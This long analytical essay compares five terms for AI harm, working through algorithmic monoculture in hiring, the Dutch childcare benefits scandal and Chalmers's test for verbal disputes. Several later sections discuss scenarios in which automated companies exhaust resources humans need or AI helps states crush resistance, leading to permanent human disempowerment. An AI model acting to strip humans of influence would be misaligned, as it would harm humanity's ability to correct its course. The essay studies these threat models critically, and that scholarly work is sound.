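Dobbe also objects to calling harm "unintended" once developers know that their systems malfunction. He thinks the label can shift responsibility to users who had no realistic way to spot the problem. Krueger had a similar objection to the word "accident".

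Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Developers of a general-purpose model can't know everything people will do with it, so they can't know which constraints it needs. He suggests that simpler models or other solutions may be better for many safety-critical tasks.

The argument about reliability is convincing, but the conclusion needs more support. The report did cover malicious uses, and Dobbe accepts that some risks call for changes to a model. If a model tells anyone who asks how to make a nerve agent, its developer has good reason to prevent that in every setting. That wouldn't make the model safe in Leveson's sense, but it would be an important improvement.

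Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, try to put the surroundings into the calculation of risk. A traditional risk analysis lists possible accidents with their likelihoods and consequences. Flehmig and colleagues reviewed standards, textbooks and research papers and found no risk formula with an explicit term for how people, technology and organisations work together. They therefore add one, called sociotechnical alignment (STA):

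Risk = STA × (accident scenarios, their likelihoods and their consequences)

An STA value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, values below 1 reduce it, and values above 1, up to a maximum of 2, increase it. The value depends on the technology (for instance, whether operators know what the AI can't do), the operators (whether they have suitable training) and the organisation (whether it puts speed before safety).

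Flehmig and colleagues' case study is about refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The study compares a basic design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its input data. A traditional analysis would usually show that the extra components reduce risk, because the AI would miss fewer leaks. But operators may not understand the new components. Suppose the components reduce expected accidents from 10 to 7 per million refuellings, but operators' confusion raises STA from 1 to 1.5. If the two numbers are simply multiplied, the result is 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 expected accidents per million, slightly more than before.

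Those numbers are invented. Flehmig and colleagues use the multiplication sign only to indicate that the factors interact. They don't give a formula for calculating STA from its three parts, and they say that how it is measured will depend on the context. A single STA value also applies equally to every scenario, although poor training might matter a great deal in a slow leak and hardly at all in an explosion. Dobbe reports that Leveson herself advises that probabilities may not be the best way to understand safety. STA is probably more useful as a reminder to examine the control room than as a measurement.

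The most recent of these critiques, *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), looks at past disasters. Its title adapts that of Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book that criticised the car industry for blaming crashes on drivers. AUC is a common measure of model performance. Kroll and colleagues argue that good AUC scores can hide dangers in the larger system, as a focus on reckless drivers once hid the dangers of cars.

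Two of their examples show how this happens. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. But the new version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. This fits what Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. In the other, a model in American healthcare used patients' costs to estimate how much care they needed. Because of existing inequalities, Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and forecasting costs more accurately wouldn't have helped. Its developers had been concerned about bias, but they didn't notice that choosing to predict costs introduced it.

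Kroll and colleagues say that before disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people knew of the dangers but failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. These examples are good evidence that organisations can ignore warnings. But they can't show how reliable such warnings are, because investigators seldom study the many cases in which someone ignored a warning and nothing happened.

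Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions, because they think these questions distract from real systems. Their examples of old disasters with organisational causes don't justify this, because a new technology might create dangers that older ones lacked.

### AI safety as a branch of engineering

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI. Their definition includes work on bias and privacy as well as on catastrophes. Like Weidinger and colleagues, they want to bring the two research communities together, but they oppose doing so by making AI safety a branch of safety engineering.

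Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the reference to engineering adds nothing if the idea means only that both fields try to prevent harm, and that the idea excludes valuable work if it means AI safety researchers must use engineering methods. For example, philosophers study whether AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources, and policy researchers propose licences for models that take a lot of computing power to train, but neither group is doing engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that funders and governments would neglect such research, and that companies could claim to care about safety while ignoring it. They add that traditional safety engineering has nothing comparable to AI systems that act autonomously.

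The objection works better against a narrow idea of engineering than against Leveson's. She includes laws, licensing and political processes in system safety, so a licence for large models would fit easily. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also count tests of a model's robustness as safety engineering, because such tests concern the reliability of components, but Dobbe thinks that people who equate this reliability with safety have misunderstood the field. The two sides therefore partly disagree about what safety engineering is. But a philosophical argument about the goals of future AI systems doesn't fit either idea of engineering, so the objection holds for arguments of that kind.

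### Does the word exclude anything?

Selbst and colleagues write that "any technology" needs both people and machines to work as intended. Even a kettle needs someone to fill it and a standard for its plug. If every technology is sociotechnical, critics can fairly complain that the word doesn't distinguish AI from a kettle, or one harmful AI system from another. Shelby and colleagues' definition has the same problem. They attribute harms from algorithmic systems in general to the interplay of technology and society, so their title would mean much the same without "sociotechnical".

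When "sociotechnical" describes research, however, it does exclude some work. According to Weidinger and colleagues, only running a model through a set of test questions isn't a sociotechnical evaluation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly use the word for research on how AI fits into larger social systems, such as work on audits.

"Sociotechnical harm" could also be defined more narrowly, as harm that remains when the technology does exactly what its designers specified. This definition would include the harm from the healthcare model, which could predict costs perfectly and still lead to Black patients getting less care than they should. It would exclude a phone battery fire caused by a manufacturing fault, even if cost-cutting at the factory contributed to the fault. But it would also exclude some speech recognition errors that better training data could correct, and these are among Shelby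 and colleagues' standard examples. Writers who want to keep all five categories have to accept a very broad term and say which social conditions matter in each case.

### Control and power

The two traditions have grown closer. Andrew Smart co-wrote both the taxonomy of harms and *Unsafe at any AUC*, and two of Shelby's other co-authors have written with Dobbe about identifying hazards in AI systems. But system safety researchers still start by asking how people lost control of a process, or might lose it, while researchers in the tradition of Selbst and Shelby also ask whose power the process serves when it is under control.

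The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why both questions matter. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and many fell into debt or had to sell their homes. According to Dobbe, AI systems that discriminated by ethnicity and income played a central part. He finds failures in all four of Leveson's conditions. The authorities did not include safeguards in their goals, acted on the systems' results, fed them illegitimate data and had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family. He argues that a proper analysis would have led to constraints against unjustified accusations and better ways to appeal.

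Suppose the authorities had done all this and every accusation was correct, but they had searched for fraud only in poor neighbourhoods and left rich tax evaders alone. If their staff had excellent training, understood the system and worked in a strong safety culture, the authorities would score well for sociotechnical alignment. Someone who followed Shelby and colleagues would still ask why the authorities watched only the poor.

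Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that questions about power and legitimacy often don't fit the language of harm reduction. For example, a family might object to secret surveillance by the state even if it never harmed them.

A system safety analysis can include inequality, but only if someone lists it as a loss. Kroll and colleagues explain that safety engineers look for ways a system could reach a defined set of losses. For a fraud detection system, a ministry might start the list with undetected fraud, while the families would probably start with false accusations and perhaps add that officials never suspected people in richer neighbourhoods.

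## When do the terms describe the same events?

A ministry and a wrongly accused family may disagree about a fraud detection system because they believe different things about it, or only because they use a word like "harm" differently. The same is true of people who argue over whether a problem with AI is structural, systemic or sociotechnical.

### A test for verbal disputes

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a way to tell these disagreements apart. He begins with a story by William James, in which people argue about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping it between them. He goes round the squirrel if this means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel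 moved, so the argument is only about the phrase "go round".

To apply Chalmers's test, people stop using the contested word and its synonyms, then look for a remaining disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal; otherwise, it probably was. Chalmers allows for exceptions when a concept is so basic that people can't express it in other words. The result also depends on who is arguing, since the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another.

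People can also agree only verbally, when they accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers use software to screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and it makes the same errors everywhere, the chance is 20%.

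The table shows what would happen, on average, to 10,000 qualified people who each applied to all ten employers.

| | Independent errors | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| People each employer wrongly rejects | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| People who pass all ten screenings | 1,074 | 8,000 |
| People who fail all ten screenings | 0.001 | 2,000 |

An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find the same error rate in both cases.

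Researchers call the second case an algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define this as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and later writers also include reliance on similar algorithms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure the effect by dividing the observed share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if errors were independent. A result of 1 means that people fail with every decision-maker no more often than chance predicts. For the ten employers, the result would be about 1.95 million.

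### How often do real systems reject the same people?

Real hiring falls somewhere between these extremes. The best evidence is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used screening software from one company, pymetrics, which assessed applicants by how they played a set of online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them.

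If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 0.016%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied. The study's calculation allows for that variation and still shows more applicants rejected from every position than chance would produce. Different employers rarely used exactly the same model, but pymetrics reused each person's game results for any application in the next 330 days, so similar models repeatedly scored the same results.

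The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 939 of the applicants through 495 models. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. But applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to reduce their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 positions if the decisions were independent.

In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections were consistent with the companies deciding independently. The two datasets differ in other ways, including the kinds of jobs, so the shared supplier may not explain the whole gap. The pymetrics study also doesn't show whether any rejection was a mistake, which the ten-employer case assumes.

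Employers may still face the problem even if they choose different language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common.

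Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the firms used language models chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would have been 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently, and 75% if they had all used the same model, since they would all have interviewed the same people. Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates. The models are also old now, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect newer ones to differ more from one another.

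Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found that the way developers train models can increase the overlap. They asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. The raw versions of the models all rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases. After the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, they did so in 17.3% of cases. But the assistant versions were better at matching candidates' skills to the job, so some of this agreement may reflect better judgement.

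Sharing parts of a system doesn't always have this effect. In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models on credit and census data. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source, although the two groups' error rates were almost identical. But among image classifiers, failures overlapped less for those built on a shared large model than for those trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

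### Does a shared model leave more people without jobs?

The ten-employer case doesn't specify how many jobs there are. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026) argues that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left without one but not how many people are. Suppose the ten employers have 5,000 vacancies for the 10,000 qualified applicants. Then 5,000 people don't get a job, whether the employers' errors are independent or shared. With independent errors, practically all of them passed at least one screening. With a shared model, 2,000 of them failed every screening and the other 3,000 passed.

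This is a good reason not to count the 2,000 as additional unemployed people. But the calculation covers only one round of hiring. If the employers use the same model next year, the same 2,000 people will fail again, while the other 3,000 will at least reach a recruiter. Bommasani and colleagues note in the pymetrics study that long unemployment can damage people's finances and health, so it matters whether the same people are out of work each time.

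Employers can lose from a shared algorithm too. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each, one after the other. Each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that ranks the candidates identically for both firms. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two firms would make better hires on average if both used their own evaluators. When they share the algorithm, the second firm gets the next person on the same ranking, which may be wrong, whereas its own evaluator would have made an independent assessment. Sharing the algorithm still leads to better hires if it is nearly perfect and the evaluators are mediocre.

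The possible size of such losses is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on them in another model of hiring and finds no grave risk to overall welfare, although overall welfare can stay high while the same 2,000 people lose every time.

### What each term would require

**Structural risk.** Suppose one employer drops the shared model and judges applicants independently, with the same error rate as before. The share of qualified people who fail everywhere falls from 20% to 4%, because that employer accepts four in five of the people the others wrongly reject. One employer can therefore greatly reduce the harm, and the company that supplies the model could reduce it even more by correcting the model. This doesn't fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea that the risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. To count as structural risk,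 the case would need a further fact about incentives, for example that independent screening is so expensive that any employer who tried it would soon give it up.

**Systemic risk (finance sense).** The employers all depend on one model, but they still fill their vacancies. Kaufman and Scott's definition requires the whole system to break down. That might happen if hospitals across a country were left without nurses because their shared model kept rejecting qualified applicants.

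**Systemic risk (AI Act sense).** The model would have to be general-purpose, which excludes the ones pymetrics built, and the risk would have to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The finding that more accurate models share more errors could help show this, but Bone and colleagues found considerable overlap among models small enough to run on a single chip. The risk would also have to significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread along the value chain. People who agreed on all these facts might still argue about the legal definition, and the argument would matter because a provider's duties would depend on it. Chalmers makes the same point about legal terms in general.

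**Gradual disempowerment.** The employers use the model for some of the work recruiters used to do, but they still need human staff and could go back to reading applications themselves. The thesis would apply only if AI were also replacing the people they hire and humans in general were losing influence in a way that was hard to reverse.

**Structural injustice.** Young's definition requires that some people gain while a large category of people is under threat. Some people do gain from the shared model, since 8,000 pass every screening instead of about 1,100. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants who found jobs also got ones they preferred when all firms shared a model. But if the model rejects CVs with an unusual layout, the 2,000 people it rejects may have nothing else in common. The overlap that Bommasani and colleagues measured in 2022 was consistently greater for individuals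 than for racial groups, so a shared model can repeatedly fail the same people without singling out a race.

The case would be closer to structural injustice if most of the 2,000 were, say, over 45. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, the share of candidates whom all ten trained models rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. At pymetrics, Black applicants passed about 90% as often as white applicants overall, which meets the American 80% guideline. But about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the results fell short of the guideline.

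**Sociotechnical harm** is the term with the weakest requirements. Under Shelby and colleagues' definition, someone must have had a bad experience, such as months without pay, because of how the model interacted with social conditions. It would be enough that employers followed the model's recommendations and an applicant had no savings. If recruiters read every rejected application and corrected the errors, the model could be just as inaccurate without anyone losing an interview.

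Once those further facts are in place, the terms describe the case as follows.

| Term | Cause | Victim | Time | Size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Pressure to use the same cheap model | Rejected applicants | As long as the pressure lasts | No fixed minimum | Rules or incentives that affect all ten employers |
| Systemic risk (finance sense) | Dependence on one model | Everyone who relies on the labour market | When the model fails | Breakdown of the market | Different models and backup procedures |
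| Systemic risk (AI Act sense) | Capabilities of the most advanced models | People and businesses in the EU | From development through use | Significant effect on the EU market | Testing and safeguards by the model's provider |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people in decisions and work | Humanity | Slowly, and perhaps permanently | Loss of human influence over whole societies | Measures that preserve human influence |
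| Structural injustice | Ordinary hiring practices | A disadvantaged group, while others gain | Already, and with each round of hiring | A large category of people | Collective action by those involved |
| Sociotechnical harm | The model, how employers use it and applicants' circumstances | Rejected applicants, especially disadvantaged ones | From the first rejection | One person may be enough | Changes to the model and to how employers use it |

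Suppose one researcher calls the case a structural risk and another calls it a sociotechnical harm. If they drop both terms and agree on why the employers share the model, who suffers and what would help, they disagreed only about words. If one thinks the supplier could solve the problem with an update and the other thinks competition would soon bring the problem back, they still disagree about a fact.

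### Overlaps that survive

"Structural cause" largely overlaps with "robust agent-agnostic process", which the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He means a process that tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who is in front.

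Critch applies the idea to a fictional economy of automated companies that eventually use up the resources humans need to survive. Software replaces managers first in one version of the story and engineers first in another, but competition to produce more leads to the same ending in both. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains in a comment that roles and market structure deserve more attention than what particular firms do.

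Critch uses a different label from Zwetsloot and Dafoe but makes much the same claim, that changing one participant achieves little while the pressure on all of them remains. He describes "structural risk" as a fairly agent-agnostic perspective, but he puts more emphasis than they do on control loops, which bring a process back on course after a disturbance. If the supplier of the ten employers' model went bankrupt and competition soon led them all to share another one, the process would be robust in his sense. If they instead used separate systems from then on, the original pressure would still have been a structural cause, but not part of a robust process.

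Critch doesn't think this kind of explanation contradicts one that focuses on individual agents, any more than biology contradicts chemistry. But the two lead to different remedies, such as making competition less intense for the first and giving each AI system better goals for the second.

Monoculture is also a form of common exposure, since the parties share an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the familiar comparison with identical crops that a single disease can destroy, and quote a description of lenders whose similar credit assessments failed together when the economy changed.

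Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when similar AI agents check each other's work, a shared error can look like genuine agreement. Similarly, a recruiter could read an applicant's ten rejections as ten separate judgements when they may be one judgement repeated ten times.

### An overlap that fails

A bank supervisor and a researcher who studies hiring could both call the employers' shared model a "systemic" problem and mean different things. The researcher might use the word as Bommasani and colleagues do in their 2022 paper, for harms that can be seen only by looking at how a person is treated by many decision-makers. The supervisor would mean that the labour market could stop working.

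Either can happen without the other. With 5,000 vacancies, the ten employers fill every job while 2,000 qualified people fail every screening. If instead the shared model crashed for a month, all ten employers would stop hiring, but no applicant would be worse off than the rest. The supervisor could prevent the stoppage by requiring a backup system, but the same 2,000 people would still get ten rejections each once the model was running again.

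## Where do the terms conceal disagreement about causes and victims?

The bank supervisor and the hiring researcher can settle their argument about "systemic" by saying what each of them means. By Chalmers's test, other disputes are about more than words, because people who have stopped using all five terms may still disagree about what causes a harm, who its main victims are, how good today's institutions are and how far technology determines what happens next. In debates about algorithmic bias, for example, people can agree on a model's errors and still disagree about why it makes them.

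### Is a biased algorithm an accident?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated "accidental algorithmic bias" as a problem that a single company or country could act on, but Lin and Chen count AI bias as a structural injustice when it makes existing inequalities worse.

They partly have different cases in mind. Suppose a company trains a speech recogniser on recordings with very few Black speakers. The company can record more Black speakers and retrain the model, and its customers will benefit whatever its rivals do. The American healthcare model that used patients' costs to estimate their needs is a harder case. Its developer could have chosen a better measure than cost, but couldn't give Black patients the treatment they had already missed.

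Zwetsloot and Dafoe also limited their remark to accidental bias. Elsewhere in the article they list segregation, war and climate change among the bad outcomes that can happen even if no one wants them. So they could accept that the bias in a lender's model had a structural cause if the model learned from house prices in a segregated city.

But researchers still disagree about why the speech recogniser fails. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, the goal that developers give a model in mathematical form, while AI ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that reproduce historical inequalities on a larger scale. Ethics researchers would ask why the company had so few recordings of Black speakers and why nobody there noticed. If the company rarely hires Black people or thinks of them as customers, its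 next product will probably have a similar fault.

Someone who sees the harm as an accident would collect better data and test the model on more groups. Someone who sees it as an inherited inequality would also want the affected people to help design the product, and regulators to check the whole industry. Roytburg and Miller report an engineering objection to such proposals, which is that calls for justice can be too vague to act on. For example, an engineer can lower an error rate from 35% to 19% but can't retrain a model to "be just".

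The record of past repairs could settle much of this disagreement. If companies close the gap in error rates and it stays closed in later products, the bias was probably an accident. If the gap keeps returning in different companies' products and harming the same groups, repairs by single companies aren't enough.

Research that tries to connect the two fields has so far focused more on the risk of discrimination and related harms than on ways to make systems fairer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the 163 papers that engaged seriously with the other field or combined its concerns with their own. Between 42% and 50% of these papers, depending on how they did this, dealt with the risk of such harms, compared with 35% of papers that didn't engage with the other field. Between 18% and 25% dealt with ways to make systems fairer, compared with 30% of the papers that didn't engage. The pattern was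 consistent, but the individual differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Do incentives cause the harm, or do powerful people?

Suppose an insurer dismisses the staff who review rejected claims and leaves the decisions to an AI system. Some seriously ill customers then wrongly lose their cover. One observer blames competition, and another blames the chief executive who signed the order.

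The case for blaming competition is that a different chief executive would have faced the same figures. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe's earlier argument that economic and military competition limits what can happen on a large scale, even if everyone can ignore it for a while.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies this reasoning to governments. It describes a scenario in which AI systems direct public resources towards the most visible problems. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions "rationally optimize it away" without malice. On this account, teaching officials to pay attention to less visible problems wouldn't be enough, because the institutions would still have a reason to remove the officials.

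But people make an institution's decisions, and some of them have far more choice than others. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that seven giant technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from investors and government agencies. He also cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can still decide not to walk through. When so few companies control the research, one company's refusal to develop a technology could matter a great deal.

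Powerful companies also help to create the incentives they face. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that AI companies have reasons to oppose some regulation to protect future profits. If the insurer had lobbied against a law requiring human review, it would have little basis for blaming competition when it later dropped that review. A company that kept such a situation going because it benefited would fit McKeown's category of deliberate injustice.

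As with Krueger's negligent developers, calling the cause structural doesn't settle who is to blame. That depends more on what the chief executive would have lost by acting differently. If the insurer would have lost 2% of its customers by keeping the reviewers, he had a workable alternative. If it would have lost 60% and closed, competition explains much more of what he did, though he could still have warned the regulator. Competition is a poor excuse for not recording more speakers for the speech recogniser, since doing so is cheap.

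Someone who blames competition would want a rule that binds every insurer at once, or a treaty if the competitors are states. Someone who blames powerful people would prefer to make executives liable, restrict lobbying or break up the largest companies. Both might support a law requiring human review, but the second person would also want to know who drafted it.

To test these explanations, researchers could compare insurers that kept their reviewers with similar ones that didn't, and check whether the law changed after large insurers lobbied. For the race to build AI, there already seems to be some agreement about the cause. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 14–16% of the papers in each group that bridged or confronted the divide discussed race incentives. Most of these agreed that competition undermines safety precautions, and mainly disagreed about whether developers and states could make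 credible, enforceable agreements. These findings come from a small group of papers, which a language model coded without an independent human check.

### Is the victim humanity or the people already worst off?

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (July 2023), Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. They observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI.

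Others did want people to talk less about the future. A *Nature* editorial that year urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. A 1 in 1,000 chance that all eight billion people die has the same expected toll as the certain death of eight million. People who focus on humanity as a whole can add that a permanent loss of human influence would also end every campaign for justice.

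But nobody can measure that 1 in 1,000, whereas a false arrest or a wrongful rejection is a documented event with a known victim. Humanity is also an unusual victim because, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, it has no central authority and no explicit goals. The paper therefore defines control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Humanity could keep this capacity even if most people had no part in using it.

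*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a similar difficulty because it represents effective human agency by a number between 0 and 1. If this number is an average, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 could mean that everyone has lost a quarter of their influence or that a quarter of the population has lost all of it. The paper acknowledges that whether to call disempowerment existential depends partly on judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented.

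Politicians can avoid choosing between groups of victims by naming them all. On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris listed threats to "humanity as a whole" and to "our most vulnerable populations" in the same speech. Chen (2023) noted in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that many people applauded Harris's mention of current harms, but that the speech still tied policy firmly to "safe AI". A list like Harris's also sets no priority for when there is only enough money to protect one group.

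Some people object to such broad definitions of safety for the opposite reason. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana complained that people were deliberately confusing existential risk with the lack of diversity in AI-generated pictures. He is right that the two differ enormously in scale, but a healthcare model that underestimates how ill Black patients are would have been much harder to dismiss than the example he chose.

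Much of the argument has been about whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Roytburg and Miller describe the fear of "deferred justice", in which equality has to wait until speculative future risks are dealt with. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this fear in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about catastrophic AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about current harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks.

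*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments on public worry leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Comparing budgets and staff numbers before and after a government adopts such an agenda would give better evidence. The cuts that Lazar and Nelson mentioned are evidence of this kind, although they don't show that investment in safety research was the cause.

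Even with perfect figures, people would have to decide whose losses matter most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose drawing a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks, and would judge every effort to prevent harm on its merits. This is sensible, but it still requires weighing a small chance of losing everything against losses that are certain to fall on people who already have little.

Those who put humanity as a whole first would fund tests for dangerous capabilities and limit how far AI may replace people, while those who put the worst off first would spend more on legal help, enforcement of discrimination law and ways for affected people to influence decisions. Some measures serve both aims. For example, a right to appeal to a human official helps a family that software has wrongly flagged for fraud and keeps a person involved in the decisions.

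### Are present institutions a good baseline?

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Their example is coffee, which people in rich areas can reliably buy because farmers, drivers and baristas all earn a living by supplying it. They acknowledge in a footnote that the coffee supply chain has problems. A badly paid coffee picker might consider those problems more important than the reliable supply.

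They also cite the share of American GDP that goes to labour, which has stayed near 60% for over a century. This shows that the economy has needed workers, but not which workers' wishes the economy served. The figure includes executives' salaries as well as cleaners' wages, and it stayed near 60% through decades of legal racial segregation.

The claim is easier to defend if dependence on people is said to secure only a minimum of decent treatment, since even the cruellest regimes have depended on people. In some countries, this dependence also led to improvements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, for instance, that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic governments had needed to invest in education. If AI ended the dependence, the victims of an unjust state would lose one of their few means of changing it. On this view, people who think today's institutions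 are deeply unjust have even more reason to worry.

The opposing view is that being needed has never been enough to protect people. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people, who had no vote and almost no legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America raises a similar problem, because other humans took those peoples' influence from them. Someone who starts from this history may doubt that keeping humans in charge is much of a safeguard.

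The two views can lead to opposite decisions about the same disability benefits office. Suppose its caseworkers approve 800 out of 1,000 eligible applicants from the majority population, but only 600 out of 1,000 from a minority. A model would approve 750 from each group.

| | Majority approved | Minority approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Model | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |

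If the present system is unjust, there is a good case for the model because it helps more people and treats the groups equally. But suppose a later government secretly orders the office to reject everyone who has joined a protest. Some caseworkers might refuse or tell a journalist, while the model would apply the new rule to every file that evening. Kulveit and colleagues value this discretion, although it also allowed the caseworkers to favour the majority. The office could keep the caseworkers and use the model to find cases they may have wrongly rejected, but that would help only if someone had the power to make them reconsider.

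Researchers could study how much being needed protects people by looking at times when a state's need for a group's labour, taxes or soldiers changed, and checking whether the group's rights changed too. If rights rose and fell with that need, preserving human work would be an important safeguard. If rights depended more on how well the group had organised, supporting unions and civil rights groups would make more sense.

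People would still have to judge whether "fairly aligned" is good enough. Kulveit and colleagues say that many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring alignment. They propose tracking figures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. If that share is only 10%, someone content with the present may be reassured, but someone else will ask who makes the other 90% of the decisions.

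### How far does technology drive the outcome?

In August 2026, Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised gradual scenarios for technological determinism, which in its strong form is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. He discusses Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and Kulveit and colleagues' thesis in detail, and praises both for covering the economy, politics and culture as well as technology. But he thinks they treat people largely as onlookers.

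Jedlička also objects that both include only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, AI companies can use their profits to influence politicians, who then help them make more profit. He thinks a realistic scenario also needs corrective feedback, in which people notice the danger and push back. Workers have pushed back against new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters demanded rules to protect them from the use of AI during their 2023 strike.

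Jedlička imagines future conflicts between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence. Such a conflict could begin before the technology is very capable, because people act on what they expect. If a firm blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, its former workers may still turn against AI. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development. If many people believe a prediction of disempowerment, their reactions could therefore help to prevent it.

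Kulveit and colleagues discuss several forms of resistance and explain why they expect each to weaken.

| Form of resistance | Kulveit and colleagues | Jedlička |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and boycotts | Employers can use AI workers, and human consumers have less money to withhold | Today's displaced professionals may organise better than earlier workers could |
| Protest and revolution | AI helps states to predict and stop unrest | Society is unlikely to reach that point without serious attempts at revolt |
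| National limits on AI | Countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't | Different laws and institutions will take countries down different paths |

Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution, but says they treat it only briefly and assume the security forces would win. But his claim about feedback is too strong, because the safeguards that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove are corrective forces. Kasirzadeh's story also includes riots and wars, though they speed up the collapse instead of preventing it.

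"Technological determinism" is also a questionable label for the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues, because the pressure they describe comes mainly from competition, which is a social process. Jedlička says he also uses the term to criticize the method of scenarios that give technical progress too much weight. That criticism is fairer, particularly for the transition. The claim that AI would defeat a revolution may be true once an army is fully automated, but until then a government has to rely on human soldiers.

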